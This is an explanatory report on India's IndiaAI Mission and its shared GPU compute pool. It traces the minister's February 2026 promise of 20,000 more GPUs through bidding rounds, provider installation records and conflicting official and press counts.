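# India's promise to add 20,000 GPUs to its national AI compute pool

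## The IndiaAI Mission and its shared pool of AI chips

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's artificial intelligence programme. Its largest component by budget is a national pool of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most developers use to build and run AI models. Private companies own the chips and rent them by the hour, through a government website, to government-approved researchers, startups and public bodies. In February 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that another 20,000 GPUs would be added to the more than 38,000 then in the pool.

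### What the chips do

An ordinary processor carries out instructions largely one after another. A GPU has many more cores, the units that do the arithmetic, so it can do many calculations at once. That suits it to training AI models, as the consultancy Deloitte explains, because a model is mostly very large tables of numbers, its parameters, and running it means multiplying those tables repeatedly.

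Training sets a model's parameters. To train a language model, software feeds it text, measures the error in its prediction of the next word, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. *Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024), an analysis for the think tank Carnegie India, puts the computation used to train OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 at 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second.

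The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which runs the Mission, told Parliament in *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025) that the 320 Nvidia A100 GPUs in India's AI supercomputer, AIRAWAT, deliver 200 petaflops on AI work, or about 0.6 petaflops each. At that rate, one A100 would need about 16 years to train GPT-3, while all 320 would need about 18 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed and lose time exchanging results. The leading models since GPT-3 have also needed far more computing.

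Engineers link chips to gain memory as well as speed. GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while an A100 GPU holds 40 or 80 gigabytes. Engineers therefore split a large model and its training data across many GPUs, which must combine their results at every step before continuing. This works well only over a very fast network, usually inside one data centre. A thousand GPUs scattered among ten companies can serve a thousand small projects, but they are much less useful than a thousand linked GPUs for training one large model.

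Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed for training, but the total grows with the number of users. A small model fits on one GPU and a large one on a handful. Users' requests don't depend on one another, so a company can spread them over separate machines. At meetings that Carnegie India attended or convened in 2024, Mohanty heard anecdotal evidence that most Indian startups used their computing for inference and did little training. The national pool is for both, according to a government release reproduced by NeGD (2025), the ministry's e-governance division.

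Indian officials use the word "GPU" a little loosely. The same release treats "AI compute units" and GPUs as one category, and the May 2025 price list, as relayed by the website veda.ng, includes Intel's Gaudi 2, an AI chip that is not strictly a GPU. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists 1,050 tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs specifically for AI, separately from the GPUs.

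### The Mission, its budget and its first target

The Union Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with an outlay of ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, about ₹104 billion or roughly $1.3 billion at the time. A crore is 10 million. A dedicated division of the state-run Digital India Corporation runs the Mission. The budget has seven headings, which the government calls pillars, plus a small allowance for overheads. The amounts below come from MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament. The descriptions come from the Cabinet's announcement, PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*.

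| Pillar | Purpose | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | GPUs for startups and researchers | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, meaning large general models that developers can adapt to many uses | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Capital for AI companies | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | University courses and training labs | 882.94 | 8.5% |
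| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and states put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | Access to non-personal data | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |

Compute, the field's word for processing capacity, thus takes ₹44 of every ₹100. Whether it should is a matter for a later section.

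The outlay is a ceiling for five years, and the yearly sums have been much smaller. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, reports that the ministry spent ₹19.24 crore on the Mission in the financial year 2024-25, cut its estimate for 2025-26 from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, and budgeted ₹1,000 crore for 2026-27. Together these three years come to less than 18% of the five-year outlay. By 9 February 2026 the division in charge had received ₹400.94 crore, about 3.9% of the outlay, according to a parliamentary answer cited by veda.ng. Low early spending is partly to be expected, because the scheme pays as people use the chips and buys few of its own. But slow take-up would also keep spending low, and the budget figures alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart.

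The Cabinet set a target of "10,000 or more" GPUs, which it wanted a public-private partnership to build. The ministry aimed to make them available by March 2026, Zee Business reported in *Centre to fund up to 50% of AI compute infra*. At the Carnegie India meetings, many technologists thought 10,000 GPUs were too few for India's ambitions, but some participants doubted there was enough Indian demand to use even that many. Mohanty found no reliable data on the use of existing machines that could settle the question.

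### Renting instead of buying

The Cabinet's announcement did not specify the form of the partnership. In 2024 S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said the government would pay up to about half the cost of creating the infrastructure. ELE Times' *Centre willing to fund 50% cost of creating 10,000 GPU capacity* reported that the government was then still considering two options: vouchers and viability gap funding, a grant for the part of a project's cost that its revenue cannot cover.

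The tender of 16 August 2024 set up something closer to a voucher scheme, in which the government subsidises GPU time and does not buy the chips. Digital India Corporation's *Inviting Applications for Empanelment of Agencies for providing AI Services on Cloud* (2024) asked companies to sell computing over the internet to authorised users. These providers bid an hourly price for each type of GPU, and the lowest bid becomes the maximum that anyone in the pool may charge for that type. The government then approves providers to offer listed chips within that limit, a step it calls empanelment. Approved users apply for time through a website, the IndiaAI Compute Portal. The government pays up to 40% of the bill for those who qualify, according to MeitY's statement to Parliament, *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025).

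Official language sometimes suggests otherwise. *Mann ki Baat* (2026), a government publication from the Central Bureau of Communication, calls the 20,000 GPUs promised in February 2026 an "additional procurement", which a reader would naturally take to mean a purchase.

The state does own some AI hardware. AIRAWAT and the machines of the National Supercomputing Mission, a programme that began in 2015, are public property and are not part of the pool. *Democratising Access to AI Infrastructure* (Jain, 2025), a white paper from the office of the government's chief scientific adviser, describes a secure cluster for 3,000 GPUs that is under construction as part of the IndiaAI Mission. The government intends it for "sovereign and strategic applications", so it evidently does not consider rented capacity adequate for its most sensitive work.

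The most obvious reason not to build a much larger AIRAWAT for everyone else is money. Mohanty judged a partnership "the only viable option" at national scale, given the limits on public funds. Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi in *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan* that the model was "relatively capital-light" and that private firms were best equipped to build such infrastructure.

Officials also expected the partnership to be quick, and the figures support them. In February 2025, less than six months after the tender, Vaishnaw told Parliament that the qualified bidders already had 14,461 GPUs running. AIRAWAT and its sister machine PARAM Siddhi-AI had 656 between them, and the National Supercomputing Mission had 1,132 in various stages of commissioning. But the bidders had those 14,461 chips in their data centres before the government approved any offers, so listing them widened access without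 adding to the number of GPUs in India.

Another argument is that AI chips improve so fast that a government buying thousands today may hold uncompetitive equipment within a few years, and would need to spend heavily again to keep up. Basis Point Insight's *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI*, an opinion piece, makes this argument and adds that compute yields little unless its owner keeps it constantly busy. Under a rental scheme, the risk passes to the providers, who have to recover the cost of each chip from capped hourly fees before newer models displace it.

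The government also hopes to create a market for AI compute. *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy* (2024) urged it to use the first 10,000 GPUs to push Indian industry into building far more. At a summit in February 2026, Krishnan said the government had "underwritten the market" by subsidising access to compute instead of data centres, according to Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*. "Underwritten" is a strong word for the scheme the ministry has described to Parliament, in which the government pays part of eligible users' bills. If few users come, a provider is left with idle machines. Krishnan told Choudhury and Tripathi that the government "assures demand by committing to procurement", but conceded that industry had raised some issues, without specifying them.

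Vaishnaw argues for the pool on grounds of fairness. In *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, he describes compute as "a public good", open to startups, academics and students at affordable rates. PIB similarly contrasted the pool with the situation in countries where a few corporations hold most advanced AI infrastructure. This is a good argument for subsidising access but a weak one for renting chips rather than owning them, since a state-owned supercomputer could offer cheap time to the same people.

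### Offered, installed, allocated, used

The government counts chips it does not own, so its totals need more careful reading than an inventory would. A GPU in the pool passes through four stages, and a hypothetical batch of 1,000 shows how much the count can differ from one stage to the next.

Suppose a provider bids 1,000 GPUs and the government accepts the bid. Those 1,000 GPUs now count as offered, although the provider may not yet have bought them. Six months later, 600 are installed, meaning they are running in a data centre with power, cooling and a network connection. The Mission assigns 400 of those to a startup that is training a speech model, so 400 are allocated. The startup is still cleaning its recordings and runs its software on only 250, so 250 are used. An official could truthfully report this batch as 1,000, 600, 400 or 250 GPUs.

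Each number also depends on different people. A provider can raise the offered total with a document, but the installed total depends on chip deliveries and electricity. Allocation depends on how fast officials approve applications and how many good ones they receive. Use depends on the users and changes from hour to hour, so it is better measured in GPU-hours (one GPU working for one hour). If the startup keeps its 250 GPUs busy for a full day, it uses 6,000 of the 14,400 GPU-hours that the 600 installed chips could have supplied.

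The portal's public list of allocations, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, gives a date, a number of GPUs and a project duration for each award, with a grand total above. A running total of awards can count the same GPUs more than once, because they become free for someone else when a project ends. If 400 GPUs go to one team for six months and then to another, the running total reaches 800, though only 400 chips exist.

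Officials often don't say whether the GPUs they count have been installed or only offered. Vaishnaw did in his answer of February 2025, which gave 14,461 of the 18,693 GPUs offered as installed. The following month PIB described a facility "equipped with" 18,693 GPUs, which makes the offered total sound like a count of working machines. PIB's later wording also leaves unclear whether the chips were running. It wrote in December 2025 that India had "achieved" 38,000, and in February 2026 that it had "onboarded" more than 38,000, which were "available" to users.

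The same vagueness appears in independent research. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, wrote that India had "provisioned" more than 34,000 GPUs as of May 2025. In June 2025, providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs that the Mission had approved, according to an Economic Times report cited by Outlook Business in *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

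## What the minister promised on 17 February 2026

Vaishnaw announced the 20,000 GPUs at a press briefing in New Delhi on 17 February 2026, the second day of the India AI Impact Summit. The summit was the fourth in a series of international government summits on AI and the first in India. DQIndia's *India to add 20,000 GPUs beyond existing 38,000* (2026) lists the junior minister Jitin Prasada among those present, along with two officials who would have to deliver the chips: Krishnan and Abhishek Singh, chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission.

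The GPUs were a small part of the briefing. Vaishnaw also talked about deepfakes, copyright, electricity and an expected $200 billion of AI investment. The state broadcaster's early report, *AI Is the Fifth Industrial Revolution* (News On AIR, 2026), left out the GPUs.

### The fullest quotation

*India aims to build consensus to harness AI for public good*, a report by the news agency Press Trust of India (PTI) published in Daily Excelsior, gives the most complete account of his words. Vaishnaw said, "We are expecting another 20,000 GPUs over and above the 38,000" already in "the common compute layer", his term for the national pool. He added that "in another one week" the government would be "placing orders for another 20,000 GPUs", and that the chips "will be deployed within the next six months".

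On this wording, the chips were to be ordered in the next week and deployed over the next six months. PTI's reporter summarised the plan the same way earlier in the story.

Millennium Post's *India seeks consensus to harness AI for public good, says Vaishnaw* has the identical quotation, but much of the surrounding text also matches PTI's, so it is probably not an independent source. *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology*, a set of edited excerpts from his summit remarks, is better corroboration. It includes both sentences, but with 13,000 existing GPUs instead of PTI's 38,000, and "Going forward" instead of "In another one week". The 13,000 is almost certainly a slip, since the same excerpts give 38,000 a paragraph earlier, and the error suggests that someone transcribed the remarks separately. If so, two transcripts support the order and the six months.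 Only PTI's version links the order to a particular week, though other journalists evidently heard Vaishnaw mention one.

### Competing versions

The journalists differed on what would happen in that week. Republic World's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs in a Week* (2026) reported that the chips themselves would arrive, as did Business Today's *India to add 20,000 GPUs in a week* (2026), published the following day. Outlook Business' *$200 Bn Investment Planned Across Five AI Layers* reported more vaguely that the ministry would strengthen the country's computing capacity within the week.

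The government's own version gave the timing only as "in the coming weeks", according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026), which carries the opening of the official release. The Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026) repeated that phrase and added a resulting total. Bizz Buzz's *AI Mission 2.0 to launch soon* (2026) and Telecom Live's *India to more than double its GPU capacity in six months* (2026) gave the same six-month timing as PTI, but differed from each other on the number of chips.

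| Account | What would happen within a week | When the GPUs would arrive | How many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Excelsior, from PTI | The government places the order | Within six months | 20,000 |
| Republic World | The GPUs arrive | Within a week | 20,000 |
| Business Today | The GPUs arrive | Within a week | 20,000 |
| Outlook Business | Computing capacity grows | "Soon" | 20,000 |
| Press Information Bureau | No mention | "In the coming weeks" | 20,000, for a total above 58,000 |
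| Bizz Buzz | No mention | Within six months | 20,000 |
| Telecom Live | No mention | Within six months | More than 50,000 |

The claim that India would add the GPUs within a week looks like an error introduced when the news was condensed. The news agency ANI sent out a story that afternoon, which Lokmat Times (2026) carried at 3:55 pm. Its first sentence says India is "expected to add" the GPUs, without giving a date. Republic World published the same sentence 19 minutes later and put the one-week timing in its headline and summary, but not in the article itself. Business Today then put the timing in its opening sentence. Neither outlet quoted Vaishnaw promising chips in a week. Most likely, somebody heard "placing orders" in a week and wrote "adding" in a week. Asianet Newsable's headline for the ANI story, *India boosts AI infra with 20,000 new GPUs, total now over 38,000* (2026), was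 misleading in a different way, because it made it sound as if the new chips were already in the total.

The minister allowed six months to deploy the 20,000 GPUs, and would have had no reason to do so if that many working chips had been ready to list. Adding 20,000 in a week would have been physically possible, since the pool can grow by thousands in a day if providers list chips they already run, as they did in the first round of bidding.

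The official "coming weeks" is harder to dismiss, because it came from the government and the officials responsible were present. The phrase may be loose drafting, or it could be accurate in a narrow sense. If "adding" a GPU means accepting a provider's offer of one, the official total could reach 58,000 within weeks even if the machines took until August. Vaishnaw's "deployed" sets a stricter standard, and his version is easier to check because "the coming weeks" has no end date.

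### One batch or two

Vaishnaw said "another 20,000" twice in two sentences. Taken very literally, that could mean 20,000 GPUs already on their way and 20,000 more to be ordered, which would bring the pool to 78,000. Or the second sentence could explain how the same 20,000 would arrive, for a total of 58,000.

The evidence strongly favours a single batch. The Press Information Bureau's total of more than 58,000, dated the day of the briefing, allows for only one batch of 20,000 on top of the existing 38,000, and PTI also reported one order for 20,000. Both could have misread Vaishnaw, but he repeated the figure twice that week. In a summit speech on 19 February he again put the pool at 38,000 GPUs with another 20,000 to come, as BestMediaInfo reported. The next day he told reporters that India had "38,000 already and another 20,000 very soon going to be launched", according to the transcript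 in Digital Watch's *Press Briefing by HMIT Ashwani Vaishnav on AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). He was listing his programme's achievements, so he is unlikely to have left out half of the new chips.

The edited excerpts from Vaishnaw's remarks are more confusing on this point. In them, he first says he is adding 20,000 GPUs to the platform, then that he is "also expecting another 20,000", and then that he is ordering another 20,000, which would total 60,000 if each were a separate batch. The first mention closely resembles his 19 February speech, while the other two are the sentences from the briefing. An editor seems to have combined remarks from the two occasions, and may have added "also" to connect them.

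The remaining account, a short item in Telecom Live, reports 20,000 GPUs in the pipeline and a separate order for another 40,000. That would mean 60,000 new chips and a pool of 98,000, though the same item gives a figure of only "over 50,000" within six months. Its author may have mistaken the two mentions of 20,000 GPUs for two batches, added them to get 40,000, and then counted the first batch again. This is a guess, but no other account mentions an order for 40,000, and what Vaishnaw said three days later is inconsistent with such an order.

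### The two deadlines

To keep the promise as quoted, the government had to order 20,000 GPUs by 24 February 2026 and have them deployed by 17 August 2026. If the six months are counted from the order instead of the briefing, the deployment deadline moves to 24 August at the latest, provided the order was on time.

The government doesn't buy the pool's chips, so it is less obvious what would count as an order. The nearest equivalent is a letter of intent, which tells a bidder it has been selected. A new tender inviting companies to bid would be a weaker step, because no company would yet have committed to supply anything. In the first round, 25 weeks passed between the tender of 16 August 2024 and the letters of intent of 7 February 2025. An order within a week was therefore realistic only if the government already had suitable bids, or if Vaishnaw meant some earlier step by "order".

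The six months probably came from the pool's own rules. Outlook Business reported that first-round providers had six months from receiving their letters of intent to install their GPUs. When the Mission raised the matter with Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacentres, which had not yet installed theirs, the companies replied that they had until 7 August 2025.

If Vaishnaw had this rule in mind, a late order would push back the providers' deadline but not his. If the letters had gone out on 1 May 2026, for example, a provider that finished on 1 November would have met its contract, but the chips would have arrived about 11 weeks after the date the minister gave the public. Officials could still truthfully have said the installation was on schedule. Checking the promise therefore requires knowing when the order went out as well as whether the providers kept to their terms.

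Deployment should mean that the chips are installed, and a rise in the official total from 38,000 to 58,000 would not prove that by itself. If a provider from an earlier round installed chips already included in the 38,000, the number of working GPUs would rise. Those chips would not count towards the promise, because Vaishnaw promised 20,000 "over and above" that total. Checking the promise would require a count of new chips by provider, with the dates they came into service.

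None of the accounts of the briefing mentions a chip model, a provider or a budget for the 20,000 GPUs. The government could deliver all of them and meet both deadlines with the newest processors on the market or with much slower ones.

### AI Mission 2.0

At the same briefing Vaishnaw said he would soon launch a second phase of the programme, AI Mission 2.0. Bizz Buzz quoted him promising "a huge focus on research and development, innovation, AI diffusion" and a stronger common compute facility. Diffusion here means getting AI into everyday use across the economy. Telecom Live's *Union Minster Ashwini Vaishnaw outlines IndiaAI Mission 2.0* (2026) reported that he wanted AI to work for small businesses and would follow the example of UPI, the shared payment system that lets Indians send money instantly between banks and apps.

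Millennium Post reported more specifically that the second phase was meant to build the infrastructure for running India's "sovereign" models nationwide. Indian organisations develop these models in India so that the country does not depend entirely on foreign ones. Twelve organisations, including the startup Sarvam AI and a laboratory of the IT company Tech Mahindra, were developing them with the Mission's support. Offering such models to the public would require a lot of computing power for inference.

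The plan was evidently at an early stage. On 20 February Vaishnaw said that the second phase would be "definitely bigger" than the first and that the government would "very soon start working on" it. He gave no budget, start date or number of GPUs.

The minister argued that the first phase's results justified a larger second phase. By his count, it had 38,000 GPUs against a target of 10,000, 12 foundation models against a target of two, and a network of 12 AI safety institutions instead of the single institute planned. The GPU comparison is the least certain, because the 38,000 may include chips not yet installed.

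Vaishnaw listed the 20,000 new GPUs with the first phase's 38,000, as part of what that phase had achieved or was about to achieve. They therefore belong to the original Mission, even though the official release presented them as the start of "the next phase" of India's AI strategy. The distinction soon became important because on 27 February he announced a target of at least 200,000 GPUs, according to Angel One's *India Targets 200,000-GPU Infrastructure to Accelerate AI Mission* (2026). Progress towards that target could easily be mistaken for delivery of the 20,000, which still had to be ordered separately and had a separate deadline in August.

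## How GPUs enter the national pool

GPUs enter the pool through rounds of bidding. The first three rounds opened between August 2024 and June 2025 and produced the 38,000 GPUs that Vaishnaw quoted. They are the best guide to how quickly another 20,000 could be added.

### Request, technical check and price bids

The first round began on 16 August 2024, when the Mission published its request for empanelment. According to Business Standard's *Govt invites bids to empanel AI infra providers under Rs 10,372cr mission* (2024), a bidder had to make 1,000 "AI compute units" available within six months of signing an agreement, and each unit had to perform at least 15 trillion calculations a second. That minimum is low, since an A100 in AIRAWAT is about 40 times faster by the ministry's rating, although the two figures may assume different levels of numerical precision.

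The request was expressly not an offer of a procurement agreement, so providers had no guarantee of any income in return.

More than 50 companies attended a meeting about the terms that August, according to IndiaAI. After smaller firms complained that the conditions were too restrictive, the ministry halved the average turnover it required of a lead bidder, to ₹50 crore, and relaxed the chip specifications, as *Government relaxes eligibility norms for procuring 10000 GPUs to benefit small players* reported. The deadline for bids moved from 6 September to 28 November.

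Each bid had a technical part and a financial part. Officials opened the technical parts of 19 bids on 2 December, invited 13 of the companies to present their plans to a committee, and passed ten, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). They looked at prices only for those ten, on 22 January 2025, after the technical review. The ten included Jio Platforms (the digital arm of the Reliance conglomerate), Tata Communications, and specialist firms such as Yotta and E2E Networks.

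### Matching the lowest price

In each of 30 categories, the lowest bid, known as the L1 rate, became the price cap, and the company that made it, the L1 bidder, gained approval first. Most categories combined a chip model with the number of chips in the machine. For example, E2E made the lowest bid, ₹170 an hour, for one version of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models. Every other company that wanted to rent out that version had to accept ₹170 or withdraw it.

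The rule works well only when several companies want to supply the same thing. Locuz's bid of ₹9,966 an hour became the L1 rate for a machine with eight H100s of a different version, although CtrlS had bid ₹252 an hour for one such chip, equivalent to ₹2,016 for eight. Locuz presumably had no rival in that category. In the next round, Vensysco cut the rate to ₹2,008.

The Mission sent letters of intent on 7 February 2025, before the companies had agreed on prices. The letters invited bidders to match the L1 rates by 12 February, according to CIO Insider's *IT Ministry Issues Letters of Intent to Bidders* (2025), but Agrawal's *10 Firms Set To Provide 14K GPUs* (2025) gives the deadline as 14 February. The six months for installation therefore started while some bidders were still deciding what to offer.

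The Mission directs all requests for a type of chip to the L1 bidder until its capacity runs out, and then to the other providers in rotation, according to Communications Today's *The IndiaAI GPU procurement makes progress*. A provider can receive work only after it has obtained its GPUs and connected its systems to the compute portal.

Yotta offered 9,216 GPUs, about half of the first round's total, but wasn't the cheapest in any category. Yotta's chief executive, Sunil Gupta, still expected the company to supply the next 8,192 H100s as soon as customers had taken E2E's 700, CIO Insider reported. But a company that is behind others in the queue has a good reason to delay buying its chips. CIO Insider expected companies to see which models attracted users before adjusting their investment and inventory. The GPUs in an approved offer may therefore not be installed until there are customers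 for them.

### Why 18,693 became 14,517

The ten companies quoted 18,693 GPUs in the first round, against a target of 10,000. In March 2025 MeitY told Parliament that they had offered 14,517 at L1 (lowest-price) rates. The bidders had not agreed to match the lowest price for the other 4,176, or 22%. A senior official who asked not to be named gave Agrawal the same explanation, rounding the number at L1 rates to 14,000.

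The 14,517 figure is easy to confuse with the 14,461 GPUs that Vaishnaw described as already installed. He was counting from the original 18,693, before companies had decided whether to match. Agrawal reported that of the roughly 14,000 GPUs left after those decisions, over 10,000 were already available, and companies including Jio and CtrlS still had to buy the other 4,000.

If both officials counted the same way, up to about 4,000 running GPUs dropped out, while nearly all the unbought ones stayed in. That would make commercial sense, because companies can probably rent running chips to someone else for more, but give up little by agreeing to a low price for chips they haven't bought. The share of high-end chips also fell, from 81% of the original offers by MeitY's count to about 70% in Agrawal's report. But the figures are rounded and the sources may define "high-end" differently, so this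 is only a plausible reading.

Most of the missing GPUs seem to have been added later. By 30 May 2025 the first-round total was 18,417, according to PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). That was 3,900 more than in March and 276 fewer than the companies had quoted. PIB did not explain the increase. The most likely reason is that some bidders accepted the L1 rates late.

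### The second and third rounds

Inc42's *Reliance Jio, Other GPU L1 Bidders In IndiaAI Mission To Get Workloads* reported that the original request lets the Mission invite new proposals every quarter, priced at or below the existing L1 rates. A round can bring in new providers, add chips from existing ones, or only reduce prices.

The second round took 14 weeks from request to results, compared with 24 for the first. The Mission published the request on 21 February 2025, opened the price bids on 22 May and announced the results on 30 May. All seven shortlisted companies passed the technical check, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. Locuz, Vensysco and Yotta were already providers. Cyfuture, Ishan Infotech and Sify had bid unsuccessfully in the first round, and Netmagic was new.

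Together the seven added 15,916 GPUs. Just over half were probably Yotta's 8,192 B200s, a newer Nvidia chip that none of the L1 bidders had offered in the first round.

Newcomers could see the published L1 rates and bid below them. Cyfuture bid exactly 10% below the first-round rate for several chips, including the H100 version that E2E had priced at ₹170. Its ₹153 bid made it the L1 bidder for that version, although its installation record shows that it had very few GPUs ready.

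The third round added about 3,850 chips and no new providers, according to *IndiaAI Mission Accelerates AI Infrastructure with 3,850 GPU and TPU Boost*, the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India's summary of an Economic Times report. Locuz offered 1,300 of Nvidia's H100s, and Ishan offered 50 of Google's TPUs. Sify offered 2,500 chips: 1,000 TPUs, 800 Nvidia H200s and 700 of Nvidia's smaller L4s. Vensysco cut its prices but added no hardware. The Mission then asked providers from earlier rounds to match the new lowest-bid (L1) rates.

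The three rounds add up as follows:

18,417 + 15,916 + 3,850 = 38,183

The total may be slightly too low. Vaishnaw later told the lower house of Parliament that the pool had 34,381 GPUs from 14 providers, according to siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push*. That is 48 more than the 34,333 announced after the second round. Cyfuture probably accounts for the difference, because its total also rose by 48, from 1,184 to 1,232. With those chips included, the three rounds add up to 38,231 GPUs.

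ICAI described the new total as "deployed hardware", but it was a total of approved offers.

### What the 38,000 consist of

IndiaAI publishes a table of approved chips by company and type. Its total of 45,081 includes chips added after round three, but comparing the table with earlier counts gives a good estimate of the pool after that round. E2E's H200s rose from 256 to 2,304 and Ishan's TPUs from 50 to 4,548. Subtracting those two increases leaves 38,535, which is within 1% of the 38,183.

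| Chip | In IndiaAI's later table | Estimate after round three | Share of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 16,496 | 16,496 | 43% |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 8,192 | 21% |
| Nvidia H200 | 7,916 | 5,868 | 15% |
| Nvidia L40S, L4 and A100 | 4,257 | 4,257 | 11% |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 1,224 | 3% |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | 1,200 | 1,200 | 3% |
| Google TPU | 5,548 | 1,050 | 3% |
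| Intel Gaudi 2 and 3 | 248 | 248 | 1% |
| Total | 45,081 | 38,535 | 100% |

By this estimate, about 90% of the chips were Nvidia's. Yotta alone had offered 17,408 GPUs, or 45% of the pool, so the installed total depends heavily on how quickly it can get its machines running.

Half of the 14 providers list between 1,000 and 1,080 chips. The request required 1,000, so these companies probably offered little more than they needed to qualify. CMS Computers and Orient Technologies each list 700 H100s, 100 Trainium chips and 200 Inferentia chips.

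Some providers are resellers. IndiaAI's table lists Google Cloud as the company behind Ishan's and Sify's offers. CMS, Orient, Locuz and Vensysco each list exactly 100 Trainium and 200 Inferentia chips. Amazon designs these chips and rents them out through its own cloud, so the four companies are almost certainly reselling at least that part of their capacity. A reseller can add chips to the pool by making an agreement with a cloud company that already runs them, whereas a company like Jio has to buy the hardware, wait for delivery and install it.

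### Installation in 2025

Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, met the providers on 16 June 2025 to review their progress. The providers had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 GPUs from the first two rounds. The Mission had announced the second-round results less than three weeks earlier, so that proportion understates how quickly they were working.

In February, Vaishnaw had counted 14,461 GPUs as installed, so the total had grown by only about 2,800 in four months. Some of that increase may have come from chips that second-round companies already owned. The comparison is rough because the companies and chips in the pool had changed, but it suggests that the providers had bought and installed few new GPUs since February.

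Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* lists the status of several providers. Its row for Yotta covers only the H100s for Sarvam AI, the startup with the Mission's largest allocation.

| Provider | GPUs due | Installed by mid-June 2025 | Timetable for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 1,256 | All | Complete |
| NxtGen | About 1,090 | 51% | 30 June |
| Yotta, for Sarvam | 4,096 | 1,504 | 10 July |
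| Cyfuture | 1,184 | 80 | Three to four months |
| Jio | 1,020 | None | Portal connection by the end of September |
| CtrlS | 1,004 | None confirmed | No date given |

E2E told Inc42 that it was the only provider that made all its approved GPUs available on the first day. A spokesperson said other providers had "taken POs approach", which seems to mean that they waited for purchase orders before committing. The government promised no minimum payment, so they had little incentive to commit sooner.

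Yotta's record shows that GPUs described as "ready" can still take weeks to deliver. In February 2025 Gupta said he had more than 10,000 GPUs ready, many of which he could make available "practically immediately". The Mission selected Sarvam on 26 April. In June, Yotta and Nvidia were still testing the last 2,592 of Sarvam's GPUs, which were due by 10 July, about 11 weeks after the selection.

Jio and CtrlS were the most clearly behind schedule. Inc42 reported that Singh expected the L1 bidders, including Jio and CtrlS, to begin receiving work by the second week of April. By late April, only Yotta, E2E and NxtGen had connected to the portal. In June, Jio was still procuring 752 H200s and 268 AMD chips, while CtrlS had shown purchase orders to the Mission but had not confirmed any installations.

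There seems to be no public confirmation that either company met the deadline of 7 August 2025. Jio planned to finish connecting to the portal by the end of the third quarter, which suggests that it would not have been fully operational by the deadline. Even if its chips were in place, users might have had to wait nearly eight weeks longer. IndiaAI's later table still lists both companies, with about 1,000 GPUs each, but it records approved offers, so it doesn't show whether either had installed any chips.

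Complaints about delays continued into 2026. In March, telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) gave the long deployment time as one reason for low use of the pool. Members of a parliamentary committee also raised delays in procuring the original 10,000 GPUs, ThePrint reported, even though the official total was by then almost four times that. Ministry officials blamed the Mission's slow spending on the time it took to set up institutions, consult interested parties and write guidelines.

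### From an order to a working GPU

How long a GPU takes to arrive depends mostly on whether the provider already has it. E2E could supply its chips at once. Yotta had described its capacity as ready, but needed about 11 weeks to finish preparing Sarvam's GPUs. Cyfuture still had to buy most of its GPUs and expected to need four or five months after its selection. Jio's schedule implied nearly eight months between its letter of intent and a full connection to the portal.

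Six months is therefore a reasonable allowance for a company that has to buy its chips, though some companies will probably take longer. The allowance also excludes the time needed to choose providers. If the Mission had published a new request on 24 February 2026 and moved as fast as it did in the second round, it would have announced the results in early June. A six-month installation period would then have ended in early December, more than three months after Vaishnaw's deadline of 17 August. A new request could have met the deadline only with chips already running or nearly ready.

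## Whether the 20,000 GPUs were added

By early December 2026 there was no public evidence that the promised 20,000 GPUs were running. The Mission selected suppliers about two months later than Vaishnaw had said it would, and it has not published how many chips they agreed to provide. The largest traceable increase is about 6,850 chips on the official list of approved offers, roughly a third of the promised number.

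Two higher totals appeared during the year. Priyadarshini (2026), in *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*, reported the IndiaAI chief executive's remark that India had around 62,000 GPUs. In late June, Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) put the number at 45,000 in its headline. The table compares these totals with statements by the government and its officials over the same months. It splits the "offered" stage into bids and approved offers because most of the confusion comes from that stage.

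| Date in 2026 | Claim | Who made it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 38,000 GPUs in the pool, 20,000 more within six months | Vaishnaw | Approved offers, plus a promise to install |
| About 27 February | India has around 62,000 | Singh | Probably includes bids |
| March | The ministry has added 24,000, for a total of 62,000 | Trade press | Probably includes bids |
| By 20 March | 38,231 from 14 providers | MeitY, to the upper house | Approved offers |
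| 25 March | "More than 38 thousand" | MeitY | Approved offers |
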